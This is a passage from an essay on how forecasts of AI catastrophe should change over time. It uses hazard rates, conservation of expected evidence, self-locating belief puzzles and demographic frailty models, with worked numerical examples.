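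Over a longer period, a hazard could rise and then fall because people become richer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model a society that decides how much consumption to give up for safety. While the society is poor, it adopts risky technologies as they arrive. As it gets richer, it values extra consumption less and has more to lose, so it spends heavily on protection. They call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve economists use for pollution that rises and then falls as countries get richer. But the fall in hazard depends on policymakers responding sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also quote Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted, without a strong defence, that humanity is in a temporary period of danger.

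Anyone who thinks humanity might avoid catastrophe for good must nevertheless expect annual risk to fall eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that permanent survival is possible only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite. A hazard of 1% a year that never declined would eventually make a catastrophe certain, and so would a much smaller one. If a person gives 10% to an AI catastrophe *ever* happening, the forecast hazards for all future years can add up to no more than about 10.5 percentage points. They can rise for decades, but eventually they have to shrink towards zero. The forecaster in the three-decade example need not expect this decline, because her 90% is only for no catastrophe by the end of 2056.

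### The conservation rule for hazards

A forecaster who expects the hazard to be higher in 2050 than in 2027 may still revise her 2050 estimate as she learns more before then. Conservation of expected evidence limits what revisions she can expect, but not in quite the same way as it does for her credence in a fixed proposition.

Let e stand for any set of things she might have learned by the start of year t. The law of total probability also holds if we consider only the futures with no catastrophe before t:

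P(T = t | T ≥ t) = sum over every e of P(e | T ≥ t) × P(T = t | T ≥ t and e)

The left side is the forecast hazard she holds today. The last term on the right is the hazard she will state when year t begins if she has learned e and conditionalizes. The weights are the probabilities of learning e *given that no catastrophe has happened by then*. So today's forecast hazard for a year equals the average of the hazards she may state when that year begins, across the futures where the catastrophe has not yet happened.

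To see why that restriction matters, suppose that the forecaster thinks a lot depends on whether governments oversee AI well. She divides her probabilities like this:

| | Weak oversight | Strong oversight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe in 2027–2046 | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Catastrophe in 2047–2056 | 3.84% | 2.16% | 6% |
| No catastrophe by the end of 2056 | 20.16% | 69.84% | 90% |
| Total | 27% | 73% | 100% |

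If 2046 ends without a catastrophe, the top row is ruled out and 96% of the original probability is left. A quarter of this (24 points) is on weak oversight and three quarters (72 points) is on strong. By then she will know which kind of oversight the world has. She will put the hazard for the coming decade at 3.84/24 = 16% if it is weak and 2.16/72 = 3% if it is strong. The weighted average is ¼ × 16% + ¾ × 3% = 6.25%, which is her forecast hazard in the three-decade example.

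Now suppose she will instead find out about the oversight next week. Her forecast hazard for 2047–2056 will either rise to 16%, which she thinks today is 27% likely, or fall to 3%, which she thinks is 73% likely. The probability-weighted average is about 6.5%, slightly above her current forecast of 6.25%.

She has made no mistake. Conservation of expected evidence applies to her credences in fixed propositions, and a hazard is one credence divided by another. Both credences are martingales, but their ratio need not be. Weak oversight makes the world less likely to reach 2047, so the 16% deserves less weight in her forecast than its current probability of 27%. Her credence in a catastrophe by 2056 does satisfy conservation. It will go to about 25% if oversight is weak and about 4% if it is strong. Weighted by 27% and 73%, these average 10%.

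Life insurers use the same kind of average, because death rates in 2050 will depend on medical advances that nobody can foresee. *Forward transition rates* (Buchardt, Furrer and Steffensen, 2018) describes how actuaries define a *forward mortality rate*, a single figure for each future date that gives the right survival probabilities despite this uncertainty. It is the average of the possible death rates on that date, with each possible future weighted by the chance that the customer is still alive in it. An insurer can then calculate its expected payments as if it knew the future death rates.

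The forecaster can also use the rule to tell when a new hazard figure is news. Suppose that at the end of 2046 she states a hazard of 6.25% for the next decade. She forecast this figure in 2026, so it is not news, even though it is about twice the 3.0% she gave for the decade just ended. A figure of 16% would mean that she had received bad news since 2026, and a figure of 3% would mean that she had received good news, even though it matches her figure for the previous decade.

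News can change the hazard for particular decades without changing the cumulative risk. Suppose a chip shortage early in 2027 convinces her that dangerous systems will arrive later than she thought, and she moves two percentage points from the second decade to the third. Her probabilities are now 1%, 1% and 8%. The hazard for 2047–2056 rises from 6.25% to about 8.2%, and the hazard for 2037–2046 falls from 3.0% to about 1.0%. She has revised both hazards, but her credence in a catastrophe by 2056 is still 10%.

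An AI company that regularly publishes assessments of the current risk from its systems could state in each one the risk it expects to report in the next. This could help readers distinguish an expected rise from an unexpected one.

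## Time windows that move with the calendar

The forecaster in the three-decade example could also state her forecast for moving windows, such as "within the next ten years". Provided that no catastrophe has happened and she has learned nothing else that matters, her figures will be:

| Said at the end of | "Within the next ten years" | "Within the next twenty years" |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1% (2027–2036) | 4% (2027–2046) |
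| 2036 | 3/99 = 3.0% (2037–2046) | 9/99 = 9.1% (2037–2056) |
| 2046 | 6/96 = 6.25% (2047–2056) | depends on 2057–2066, which her forecast leaves out |

The ten-year figures are the decade hazards from the previous section. Her twenty-year figure more than doubles between 2026 and 2036, although she has not changed her mind about how the danger compares across decades.

A critic who applied conservation of expected evidence to her words would wrongly tell her to say 3% now. The critic would reason that her ten-year figure in 2036 averages 3%, because there is a 99% chance that she will say 3.03% and a 1% chance that the catastrophe will already have happened, which we can count as zero. But saying 3% now would mean assigning 3% to 2027–2036, and she has no new reason to worry about that decade. By the same argument, she should look ahead to 2046 and say 6% now, which would move the danger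 of the third decade into the first.

### Putting the dates back

To check whether she has really changed her mind, we replace the moving window with calendar dates and compare her credences for the same years. "Within the next ten years", said at the end of 2036, means "between 2037 and 2046". In 2026 she gave a catastrophe in those years a 3% chance, and at the end of 2036 she gives it 3.03%. The small rise comes from ruling out a catastrophe in the first decade.

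Conservation of expected evidence applies again when the claim has fixed dates. Her credence in a catastrophe between 2037 and 2046 will be 3.03% if the first decade is safe and zero if it isn't, so her expected credence is 99% × 3.03% + 1% × 0 = 3%, the same as her credence now. For the twenty-year figure, the dates are 2037 to 2056, and her credence rises from 9% to 9.1% if the first decade is safe.

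The two kinds of change are harder to separate when someone gives a new figure every year, because successive ten-year windows share nine years. At the end of 2027, her window loses 2027 and gains 2037. If she spreads each decade's probability evenly, 2027 had 0.1% and 2037 has 0.3%, so her ten-year figure should rise from 1% to 1.2%. If she announces 1.5% instead, about 0.3 points of the increase is a real revision. A reader who has seen only "1%" and "1.5%" can't work this out without knowing what she thought in 2026 about the risk in 2037. If she had also published a twenty-year figure in 2026, the reader could have made a rough estimate.

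An estimate for a moving window can also stay the same when the forecaster has changed her mind. If in both 2026 and 2036 she puts the risk over the next twenty years at 4%, she has cut her credence in a catastrophe between 2037 and 2056 by more than half.

### Years until a milestone

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability raise the same issue, except that the number of years remaining should normally go down. Suppose that in 2026 someone expects AI to match human experts at nearly all work in 2040, fourteen years away. In 2030 she should say ten years, if nothing has changed her mind. She can foresee this in 2026, but her answer then should still be fourteen. If she still says fourteen in 2030, she has moved the date to 2044, and we can ask her what new evidence persuaded her.

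The expected date itself, meaning the probability-weighted average, should not drift predictably. Suppose that at the end of 2026 she gives 25% to the milestone arriving in 2030, 30% to 2036 and 45% to 2046, so her expected date is 2039. At the end of 2030 she will know whether it arrived that year. If it didn't, she will give 40% to 2036 and 60% to 2046, and her expected date will be 2042. The average of 2030 and 2042, weighted by 25% and 75%, is 2039, the same as her expected date in 2026.

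So her date will probably slip by three years, and this wouldn't show that she had forecast badly. It can even slip by a year every year. Someone who gives the milestone a constant 5% chance of arriving each year expects to wait twenty years, and will still expect to wait twenty more each year it hasn't arrived. Each year, her expected date has a 95% chance of moving one year later and a 5% chance of moving nineteen years earlier, so the expected change is zero. A forecaster who keeps saying that fusion power is thirty years away, as in the old joke, could be coherent for the same reason. But it is odd to assume a constant chance for a milestone that researchers seem to be steadily approaching, because their progress should make arrival more likely each year.

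Forecasters often give a median date instead, the first year by which they think arrival is at least 50% likely. The expected future median can differ from the current one even when the forecaster makes no error. In the example, her median is 2036 now. At the end of 2030 it will be 2030 if the milestone has arrived (25% likely) and 2046 if it hasn't (75% likely), for a weighted average of 2042. An average date doesn't exist for a forecaster who thinks the milestone may never arrive. The probability of arrival by a stated year avoids both problems. She gives 55% to arrival by the end of 2036. At the end of 2030 this will become 100% or 40%, and its expected value is 25% × 100% + 75% × 40% = 55%, the same as now.

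### Beliefs about what time it is

A *self-locating belief* is a belief about who, where or when you are. Bradley (2007) gives the simplest problem case in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs*. You are certain that it is January. Soon you will be certain that it is February, and you will be right both times. Conditionalization can't produce this change, because it can't lower your credence in something you are already certain of. David Lewis thought such beliefs would require very little change to decision theory, which Bradley calls an uncharacteristic blunder.

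The problem also arises without complete certainty. Bradley imagines someone who is almost certain that it is Tuesday and knows that a clock is about to strike midnight, after which he will be almost certain that it is Wednesday. A minute before midnight, he would be foolish to stop believing that it is Tuesday, even though someone who knows what evidence is coming should normally update immediately. The critic who wants the forecaster to say 3% now is asking for the same premature update.

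Bradley calls this kind of change *belief mutation*. "Today is hot" turns into "yesterday was hot" without any new evidence. To explain what stays the same, he uses the philosopher John Perry's distinction between the *content* of a belief and its *role*, the way the person thinks of that content. The content, that a particular day is hot, stays the same overnight, while the role changes from "today" to "yesterday". Similarly, the forecaster thinks of a catastrophe in 2037–2046 as "ten to twenty years away" in 2026 and as "within the next ten years" in 2036. Conservation of expected evidence applies to the content.

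Bradley defends a general principle about such cases, the *Relevance-Limiting Thesis*. Under this principle, if you knew all along where you would be, merely getting there should not change your credence in anything that isn't self-locating. In his example, a rollercoaster passenger can see the top of the loop ahead and is certain she will reach it, so she learns nothing new about the world when she arrives.

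Another philosopher, Mike Titelbaum, offers an apparent counterexample. A soldier under bombardment knows that the shelling will stop at midday, but not whether he will live that long. When he sees on his watch that it is midday, he becomes certain that he has survived. Bradley answers that the soldier has learned both the time and that he was alive at midday, and that only the second is news about the world. The forecaster will be in a similar position at the end of 2036. Although she always knew that 2037 would come, she will have learned that the decade before it was safe, which is why her 3% becomes 3.03%.

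Spohn (2017), in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, reaches the same conclusion with formal rules. He represents each possibility as a complete history of the world paired with a time that might be now. As a person feels time pass, they shift their probabilities for what time it is. Their credences in dated claims stay the same, because these claims concern only the history.

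He also proves that for someone who is certain what time it is, every claim containing "now" or "tomorrow" has the same probability as some dated claim. A forecaster who knows the date can therefore rewrite her windows with dates without changing her probabilities. Spohn's discussion of a man called Rip suggests that it helps to do this promptly. On 4 July Rip is 70% confident that it is raining. He falls asleep and wakes up much later with no idea of the date. He can't transfer his 70% to "it rained yesterday" or any similar sentence, but if he knew the date when he fell asleep, he can keep it for "it rained on 4 July".

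### The prisoner without a clock

The averaging rule can seem to fail when people lose track of time. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius published an example of this in 2003, in which nobody forgets anything or reasons badly.

In Bradley's version, a fair coin decides whether a prisoner will be executed. A sympathetic guard agrees to let him know the result. The guard will turn off the light in the cell at midnight if the coin landed heads and leave it on if it landed tails. The prisoner enters the cell at 6 p.m. and has no clock, so he has to guess the time from then on.

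At 6 p.m. his credence in tails is 50%. As the evening goes on, he becomes less sure of the time. Bradley suggests that he might be 80% sure of it to within ten minutes at 7 p.m., but only 50% sure at 11 p.m. At some point before midnight, he begins to think it may already be past midnight. If it were, and the coin had landed heads, the cell would be dark. The light is still on, so he rules out that combination, and his credence in tails rises above 50%.

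Spohn works out an example in whole hours. At 11 p.m., going only by his sense of time, the prisoner assigns probability 1/9 to 9 p.m., 2/9 to 10 p.m., 3/9 to 11 p.m., 2/9 to midnight and 1/9 to 1 a.m. He therefore thinks there is a one-third chance that it is midnight or later. The light is certain to be on before midnight and has a 50% chance of being on afterwards, so the probability that it is on is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. The probability that it is on and the coin landed tails is 1/2. When he sees that it is on, his credence in tails should therefore be 1/2 ÷ 5/6 = 60%. His credence that it is still before midnight also rises, from 67% to 80%.

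The light is on at 11 p.m. whichever way the coin landed. If the prisoner knows how his sense of time works, he can predict at 6 p.m. that his credence will be 60% by 11 p.m. either way. But it would be absurd for his credence to be above 50% at 6 p.m., when all he knows is that the guard has tossed a fair coin.

Bradley replies that the prisoner does get ordinary evidence about the world. Bradley measures the evening in units of how long it feels. The prisoner might learn, for example, that the light is still on after eight units. At 6 p.m. he could not be sure of this, since eight units might last beyond midnight. Using Spohn's numbers for that moment, he has a 5/6 chance of finding the light on and being at 60%, and a 1/6 chance of finding it already off and being at zero. The average is 50%, as it should be.

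So the averaging rule holds for "when eight units have passed" and fails for "at 11 p.m.". Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004), in *Stopping to Reflect*, explain the difference using the idea of a *stopping time*, a moment that a person can always recognise when it comes. 11 p.m. is a stopping time for someone with a watch, but the prisoner has none. They argue that a rational person need not always follow the two principles that Arntzenius was testing, conditionalization and reflection (deferring to one's later credence). On their account, someone who forgets nothing and conditionalizes need not defer to their later credence when "later" is not a stopping time, unless learning that "later" had come would leave that credence unchanged. The prisoner's credence would change, because if someone told him at 11 p.m. what time it was, he would go straight back to 50%.

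A variant by John Collins shows this without any vague guesses. The prisoner's cell has two clocks, one reading 6:30 p.m. and the other 7:30 p.m. Both run at the proper speed, and he thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the later clock is right, then at 11:30 p.m. neither clock has reached midnight, and his credence in tails is still 50%. If the earlier clock is right, then at 11:30 p.m. the later one already reads 12:30 a.m. and the light is on. He can then rule out the possibility that the later clock is right and the coin landed heads. That leaves three equally likely combinations, two of which include tails, so his credence in tails is 67%. His credence at 11:30 p.m. therefore averages about 58%.

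He can recognise the moment just after the later clock reaches midnight. At that moment, there is a 25% chance that the light has gone off, which would put his probability of tails at zero, and a 75% chance that the light is on, which would put it at 67%. The weighted average is exactly 50%.

The better-known Sleeping Beauty puzzle has the same source. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Bradley says that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be one half. Spohn says one third, which means she can foresee before the experiment begins that her credence will fall from one half. Halpern, in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, argues that the trouble comes mainly from her not knowing what time it is, rather than from the drug. The same analysis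 applies to a version he describes without any forgetting, in which a person doesn't notice time passing and the experiment lasts one round after heads and two after tails.

### With a calendar on the wall

These puzzles hardly affect someone forecasting AI risk, because she knows the date. The end of 2036 is a stopping time for her, so her possible credences then in any dated claim must average to her credence now. The day a company announces its next model is also a stopping time, even though she can't say today when that will be. Her credence in a dated claim such as "a system able to overpower humanity exists on 1 January 2030" follows the ordinary rule, even though she may be very unsure how close developers are to building a dangerous system, which can feel like the prisoner's uncertainty about midnight.

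The rule can fail for moments that nobody could recognise at the time, such as the eve of the catastrophe. She may expect her credence to be perhaps 60% by then, but this gives her no reason to raise her 10% now, because only some futures contain a catastrophe and she won't know when she has reached its eve. The rule also fails for the moment when her credence peaks. Her highest credence between now and 2056 can't be below 10%, since she starts there, and in some futures it will be much higher, so its average is above 10%. She can tell when her credence first reaches 30%, however, so the rule still limits the chance of that ever happening to one in three.

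## Credences that rise or fall predictably without error

The forecaster's credence in a catastrophe between 2027 and 2056 should average 10% across the possible outcomes at every later date, but it will probably fall. If the first decade is safe, she can rule out a catastrophe in that decade, to which she had assigned 1%. Of the remaining 99 percentage points, 9 are on a catastrophe in the second or third decade, so her credence falls to 9/99, or about 9.1%. After a second safe decade, 6 of the remaining 96 points are on a catastrophe, so her credence falls to 6.25%.

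In 2026 she is already 99% sure that the first of these falls will happen. She still shouldn't start at 9.1%, because there is a 1% chance that the catastrophe comes in the first decade and takes her credence to 100%:

1% × 100% + 99% × 9.1% = 1% + 9% = 10%

The same check works for the end of 2046, when the average is 4% × 100% + 96% × 6.25% = 10%.

Vladimir_Nesov and colleagues advise people to "update now" when they can foresee which way a credence will change. A reader who followed this advice would wrongly tell her to lower her 10%.

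If nothing happens and she learns nothing else that matters, her hazard and her credence move in opposite directions:

| At the end of | Hazard for the next decade | Credence in a catastrophe in 2027–2056 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1% | 10% |
| 2036 | 3.0% | 9.1% |
| 2046 | 6.25% | 6.25% |

In 2036 she could truthfully say that the coming decade is about three times as dangerous as the last one seemed at its start, and also that she has become slightly less worried about a catastrophe happening by 2056. The two columns are equal in 2046 because only one decade is left before 2056.

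Her credence falls by about 0.09 points a year in the first decade and about 0.6 points a year in the third. If h is the hazard for a period and C is her credence at its start, getting through the period safely lowers her credence by h(1 − C)/(1 − h). A safe year lowers it more when the hazard is high, because it rules out a more probable catastrophe.

### A slow slip and a rare jump

Thomas Kwa's post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* started a forum discussion about how such credences move. Kwa imagined a credence in AI doom that starts at 50% and moves up or down one point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%, which takes 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, the credence moves four or five times a week.

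A commenter, Lawrence, replied with a case at the other extreme. He spread a 50% chance of doom evenly over the next ten years, put no chance on any later date, and assumed that nobody learns anything until doom happens or the ten years end. The credence then falls by about 0.096 points in a typical week, which is 50 points divided by 520 weeks. The expected number of weeks with a change of more than one point is 0.5, since there is one such week if doom happens and none if it doesn't.

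The 0.096 is an average over ten safe years. The first safe week lowers the credence by about 0.05 points and the last by about 0.19. The drops grow because the weekly hazard doubles over the ten years, for the same reason that it rose in the search for socks, and because a given hazard lowers the credence by more when the credence is lower. After five safe years, a quarter of the original probability has been ruled out. Of the remaining 75 points, 25 are on doom, so the credence is 33%. The average credence is still 25% × 100% + 75% × 33% = 50%.

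In both cases, the squared changes have an expected total of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Kwa's model spreads this over thousands of small steps, while nearly all of Lawrence's comes from a single jump with a 50% chance of happening.

The two men later agreed in a joint statement that some models produce a change of at least one point in most weeks and others don't, but that Lawrence's assumption of no evidence before the end is "almost never the case for sufficiently smart agents". Kwa expects news about a new AI model to arrive over many months, as its developer publishes test results, the public tries it, and researchers check whether it deceives them. Another commenter expected that, for long-range questions with a deadline, the credence would decline steadily as the date approaches and occasionally rise by a lot when people learn something that makes the event more likely.

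### Becoming more worried about something unlikely

A person's credence in a claim can also be likely to rise even if they think the claim is probably false. Carlsmith gives an example he credits to Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher. You are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, and otherwise you will survive it.

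Your credence in dying is 80% × 10% = 8%. A mile downstream, there is an 80% chance that you will find no sign and your credence will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will see the sign and it will fall to zero. So you are 80% confident that you will become more worried about something that you are 92% confident won't happen. Most likely, with a probability of 72%, your credence will rise from 8% to 10% and then fall to zero once you are over a small waterfall.

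Grace's other example is a long car trip planned for 3 p.m., with a 10% chance of being canceled. Suppose the chance of an accident is 0.1% if you go. In the morning, your credence in having an accident on the trip is 0.09%. It rises to 0.1% as the afternoon approaches and nobody cancels. Once you are driving, it falls as the remaining distance shrinks, just as the forecaster's 10% falls over her three decades.

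Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views about AI follow this pattern. Someone may think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably arrive by 2070, that it would bring a small risk of doom, and that there is almost no risk without it. This person should expect to grow more worried as years pass without an "AI winter" (a long slump in AI progress), which corresponds to the sign. If AGI arrives and all goes well, the worry will go away.

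But this works only if you can't tell a big waterfall from a small one until you are nearly there. Suppose that a mile upstream you would hear a loud roar with 90% probability if the waterfall is big and 20% if it is small. You then have about a 22% chance of seeing no sign but hearing the roar, which would raise your credence in dying to 33%. You have a 58% chance of seeing no sign and hearing no roar, which would lower it to 1.4%, and a 20% chance of seeing the sign. Your expected credence is still 8%, but your credence is now 78% likely to go down.

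Carlsmith says we should expect some such clues about AI and look hard for them, but he also fears that things could seem fine until shortly before they go very wrong. He leaves open which kind of evidence will come first. Someone who predicts that they will become more worried about AI therefore needs a view about when the evidence will arrive, as well as how likely doom is.

### Waiting for a solution

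The forum post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* responds to people who see a friend's worry about AI rise a little every year and tell the friend to skip ahead to where the trend is heading. It uses a simple model in which either an AI apocalypse happens or someone works out, at a random time, how to align AI with human goals. Each period without a solution makes the apocalypse slightly more likely, and a credible solution would make it much less likely.

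For example, suppose that the catastrophe will come at the end of 2046 unless someone finds a solution first. A forecaster gives 4% to a solution in each of the twenty years from 2027 to 2046, which leaves 20% for the catastrophe. If 2027 passes without a solution, her credence in the catastrophe rises to 20/96 = 20.8%. If someone finds one, it drops to zero. Her expected credence is still 96% × 20.8% + 4% × 0 = 20%.

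After ten years without a solution, her credence is 20/60 = 33%, and after fifteen it is 50%. The reasoning is the same as in the search for socks, with years instead of drawers.

An observer who saw her credence rise from 20% to 33% in ten years and told her to go straight to 100% would be ignoring the 67% chance that somebody still finds a solution in time. Carlsmith warns against the same mistake in someone whose estimate of a candidate's chances climbs to 95% and who then treats the election as certain.

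One reader of the post recalled that the odds fell steadily in prediction markets on whether leaders such as Vladimir Putin would be killed before a certain deadline. Those odds fell because less time remained for the event to happen, whereas in the alignment model the risk rises because less time remains for the thing that would prevent it.

For AI, both may be true at once. Suppose the catastrophe can strike in any of the twenty years, with a 1% probability for each, and we keep the 4% a year for a solution that would permanently end the danger. Her credence again starts at 20%. A year in which neither happens removes one percentage point of catastrophe and four of solution, so her credence is 19/95, or still 20%. It stays level because catastrophe made up a fifth of the probability removed, the same as its share of the total. Her credence would have fallen if catastrophe had made up more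 than a fifth of the probability removed, and risen if it had made up less.

### Moving towards what one thinks is true

Carlsmith proposes a rule of thumb that people should generally expect new evidence to move them towards what they now think is true. He imagines someone who is 90% confident that Trump will win an election and is about to watch a debate. Suppose Trump has an 80% chance of winning the debate if he is going to win the election, and 20% if he isn't. The viewer should then expect to become more confident, because they should give a 74% chance to Trump winning the debate, which would raise their credence to about 97%. If he loses the debate, it would fall to about 69%.

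By this rule, someone who thinks AI doom unlikely should expect to become calmer over the years. Carlsmith doesn't think his earlier self saw it that way. His 5% estimate in 2021 may have implied that he was already about as worried as he would ever have good reason to be, but he doubts he would have said so if asked.

The rule correctly predicts where a credence will end up, but it is less reliable for the changes along the way. If your credence is 8% and you will eventually learn the truth, there is a 92% chance that it will end at zero.

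Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that if a claim is true, each update will on average raise a Bayesian's credence in it, unless the evidence has no bearing on it. This doesn't conflict with conservation of expected evidence, because the average covers only the futures in which the claim is true.

Even in those futures, the credence can be more likely to fall than to rise. In their example, Alice gives a 10% probability to a die being loaded so that it lands on five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6. If it is loaded, there is an 80% chance that her first throw won't be a five, and her credence will fall to 9.6%. A five would raise it to 11.8%. Her average credence after the throw is still slightly above 10%, as the theorem requires.

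The three-decade forecaster is in a similar position. If a catastrophe will happen by 2056, there is a 90% chance that it won't happen in the first decade, and her credence will fall to 9.1% even though the catastrophe is still coming. In the other 10% of cases, it happens in the first decade and her credence jumps to 100%. Her average credence at the end of that decade, given a catastrophe by 2056, is therefore about 18%.

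These two cases don't break Carlsmith's rule, since Alice thinks the die is probably fair, the forecaster thinks there will probably be no catastrophe, and each expects to become more confident. The waterfall does break it, and a stronger theorem that Hart and Rinott (2020) prove in *Posterior Probabilities* helps explain why. If your credence in a claim is p, the probability you now give to later having credence q is q/p times as high conditional on the claim being true. At the waterfall, your credence in death is 8%, and you see an 80% chance that it will rise to 10%. If you are going to die, that chance is 10/8 × 80% = 100%. If you are going to survive, your credence in survival has to fall from 92% to 90%, and the chance of that is 90/92 × 80% ≈ 78%. So even if you are going to survive, you will probably become more worried first.

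An observation raises your credence in a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The rule of thumb fails when the observation you expect is slightly more likely on the view you reject. Suppose Alice's die, if loaded, showed a five only one time in ten. Any other number would then count slightly in favour of loading. Alice would be 84% confident that her credence in loading would rise from 10% to 10.7%, while still thinking that the die is probably fair.

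Hart and Rinott warn that someone who knows more than whether the claim is true may expect credences to move differently. Someone who knows only that you will survive the river expects your credence in surviving to rise on average, but if they also know that there is a small waterfall ahead, they can be certain that your credence will first fall from 92% to 90%. Similarly, someone convinced that AGI will arrive and turn out well may have good reason to predict that everyone else will get more worried in the meantime.

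### How far a predictable rise can go

Suppose your credence is p, and you think there is a probability q that it will rise to r by a certain date. By the 1/x limit from earlier, r can be at most p/q, and it can be that high only if your credence will otherwise fall to zero. If you are 50% confident of the rise, it can at most double your credence. At 80% confidence, it can increase your credence by at most a quarter, and at 99%, by about a hundredth. The waterfall reaches the limit exactly, since 8%/80% = 10%.

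The rise has to be smaller if the bad case for the prediction is a fall to some level f above zero. Balancing the two gives

r − p = (p − f) × (1 − q)/q

If the probability of a rise, q, is 80%, then (1 − q)/q is a quarter, so the rise is a quarter of the possible fall. In Carlsmith's GPT-6 example, the possible fall was 32 points and the rise was 8.

The limit also applies to a long series of small rises. In the alignment model, the forecaster's credence goes from 20% to 50% in fifteen yearly steps, and at the start of each year, she is more than 90% confident that it will rise again. But the chance that all fifteen rises happen is only 40%, which is exactly the limit of 20%/50%.

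Large falls can be much more predictable than large rises, at least from a low starting point. A fall from 10% to 5% is also a rise from 90% to 95% in the credence that nothing happens, so its probability can be as high as 90/95, or about 95%. A rise from 10% to 20% can be at most 50% likely. A commenter on the forum copy of Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* works out that a rise from 20% to 30% can be at most two thirds likely, and a fall from 30% back to 20% at most seven eighths likely.

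Carlsmith's 5% estimate left room for only a small predictable rise. He also gave a 65% chance that people would develop sufficiently advanced AI agents by 2070, and the risk depended on those systems. If he saw them developed, his credence in doom should have averaged only 5%/65%, or about 8%. When he imagined facing machines that surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than an 8% credence would suggest, and he concluded that the 5% had been too low.

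## Estimating an unknown hazard from years without catastrophe

The forecaster in the three-decade example learns from a safe decade only that the catastrophe didn't happen in that decade. For someone who doesn't know how large the hazard is, a safe year is also evidence that the hazard is low.

Suppose a second forecaster thinks the annual hazard is the same every year, with a 50% chance that it is zero and a 50% chance that it is 10%. Her *stated hazard*, the probability she gives to a catastrophe in the coming year, is 5%, although she is sure the true hazard is not 5%.

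If the year is safe, all 50 points of her credence in the safe world remain, but only 45 of the 50 points on the dangerous world, since that world had a 10% chance of ending the year in catastrophe. Her credence in the dangerous world is now 45/95 = 47.4%, and her stated hazard is 4.7%. The hazard has not changed in either world. If the safe years continue, her figures will be:

| Safe years so far | Credence in the dangerous world | Stated hazard |
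|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 47.4% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 4.1% | 0.4% |

She could write down this table before the first year begins. Her credence in the dangerous world still obeys conservation of expected evidence, because a catastrophe would prove she was in that world and raise her credence to 100%. Her expected credence is therefore 5% × 100% + 95% × 47.4% = 50%.

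Her cumulative risk over thirty years is also lower than a constant hazard of 5% a year would give. That hazard would make the chance of catastrophe 79%, but hers is about 48%, because a catastrophe in that time is almost certain in the dangerous world and impossible in the safe one. Converting an annual figure into a cumulative one therefore requires knowing whether the forecaster is confident of the annual figure or has averaged two very different possibilities.

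### A result from the study of mortality

Demographers faced the same problem with death rates. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) developed life tables for populations whose members differ in frailty. Frail people tend to die first, so those who reach ninety were, on average, sturdier from the start than others born in the same year. The group's death rate therefore rises more slowly with age than each person's risk does, and standard methods underestimate how fast individuals age.

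The forecaster's two possible worlds correspond to the two kinds of workers in an older model, which Vaupel and Yashin discuss in *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*. The model has "movers", who change jobs often, and "stayers", who rarely do. As the movers leave, the departure rate among the remaining workers falls towards that of the stayers, even if nobody's habits change.

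To get the general rule, write wᵢ for her credence in world i and hᵢ for the hazard in it. Her stated hazard is the average:

h̄ = sum over all worlds of wᵢhᵢ

This average can change because the hazard within some world changes, or because her credences shift as time passes safely. A world more dangerous than average loses credence at the rate wᵢ(hᵢ − h̄), and a world less dangerous than average gains it by the same formula. Multiplying each world's loss by its hazard and adding up gives the sum of wᵢhᵢ(hᵢ − h̄), which is the variance of the hazard across worlds. So:

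change in stated hazard = average change within worlds − variance across worlds

*Unobserved population heterogeneity* (Vaupel and Missov, 2014) gives a short proof of this equation for populations. The equation is exact when hazards are continuous rates. For yearly steps, the variance must be divided by the probability of a safe year, and the average change must be weighted by the credences held after that year. In the two-world case, each hazard is 5 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. Dividing this by 0.95 gives a fall of 0.26 percentage points, from 5% to 4.74%.

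### What it takes for the figure to rise

A person who predicts that their stated hazard will rise if no catastrophe occurs must think that the danger within worlds is growing fast enough to outweigh the variance. A small increase in the dangerous world may not be enough. In the two-world case, the dangerous world's hazard would have to rise from 10% to about 10.6% in the second year, and to about 30% by the eleventh, just to keep the stated hazard at 5%.

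She can't keep stating 5% a year for long, because she started with half her credence on a world with no danger, so her cumulative risk can never exceed 50%. After thirteen safe years at a stated 5%, she would have less than 3% credence left in the dangerous world. Even if she were certain that the dangerous world would end in the fourteenth year, her estimate for that year would be below 5%.

The variance matters much less when the hazards are small. Suppose the first forecaster's 0.1% for 2027 is the average of two equally likely possibilities, no hazard and a hazard of 0.2%. The variance then lowers her stated hazard by about 0.0001 percentage points a year. She expects the danger to grow from 0.1% to 0.3% a year over the first decade, or about 0.02 points a year. That growth is two hundred times as large as the reduction, so she can still expect her stated figure to rise for now.

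Over a longer period, a forecaster's stated hazard can peak and fall even if the danger grows in every world she considers possible. Vaupel and Yashin derive the curve for populations in which each person's risk rises in a straight line, but more steeply for some people than for others. Suppose the forecaster's average world starts with no hazard and adds 0.1 percentage points of annual hazard each year. She is very unsure of the slope, so she gives it a gamma distribution, as they do, with a standard deviation equal to the average. Under their formula, her stated hazard peaks at 2.2% after about 45 years, when the average world's hazard would be twice as high. It then declines because surviving that long is evidence that the steepest slopes are probably wrong.

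She will also learn from evidence other than survival, such as tests of new systems, which could raise or lower her estimate. By the conservation rule for hazards, the equation still gives the change she should expect, though the actual change may differ.

### Safe years before the danger arrives

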